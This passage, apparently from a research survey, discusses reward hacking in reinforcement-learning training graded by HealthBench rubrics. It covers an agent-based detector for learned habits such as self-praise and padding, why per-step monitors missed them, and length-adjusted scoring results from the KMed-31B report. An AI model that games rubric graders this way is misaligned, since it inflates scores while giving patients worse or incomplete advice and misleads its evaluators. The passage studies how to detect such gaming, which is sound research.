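The detector is a language model agent that is given the prompts, replies, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late replies to identify a habit that may have spread, measures that habit with code, and narrows down when it began. In the three HealthBench runs with hacking, the best version's estimate of the start was off by 5 to 7 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 10 to 22 steps with an Opus model. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately flagged nothing in any of these runs, because a single reply that wishes the patient well looks normal.

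All the runs in this comparison contained hacking, so the results don't measure false alarms. The planted habits are also easy to spot once someone compares enough replies. A policy that learns to meet half of each compound criterion shows no such obvious pattern, and Mahmoud and colleagues found wrong credits of that kind most often. Five of the researchers audited the reference dates by reading outputs, which is adequate for finding self-praise, but clinicians would need to read the outputs to find hacking that consists of subtly incomplete medical advice.

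### Adjusting scores for length

Both faults tend to make replies longer, so a benchmark can at least stop rewarding the extra length. HealthBench Professional does this by deducting points from replies over 2,000 characters. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the benchmark's cases as conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model from the Korean company NAVER, shows how much the adjustment can change a conclusion. The team trained the same policy for 200 steps with two rewards, a weighted sum and one overall score, and GPT-5-mini graded the results.

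| Benchmark | Weighted sum | One overall score |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, unadjusted | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench-Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |

The policy trained on the weighted sum scores higher in both unadjusted comparisons and lower in both adjusted ones. Its replies grew to about twice the length of the other policy's, and they met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, compared with 72.9% for the other policy. The team chose the overall score for its final model but still reports unadjusted headline results on HealthBench. It acknowledges that the adjustment changes the order of the models on HealthBench-Hard.

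A drop from 56 to 4 seems too harsh to take literally. Length alone does not make a reply that earns more than half the available points nearly worthless to a patient, and a length deduction suited to busy clinicians may not suit a worried parent. The adjustment is more useful as a warning that someone should read the replies when it reverses the ranking of two policies.

Deducting points for length addresses only the symptom. It penalizes necessary and pointless warnings alike, and it doesn't penalize a short reply that gives the wrong dose. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, shortening the replies barely improved the consensus score.
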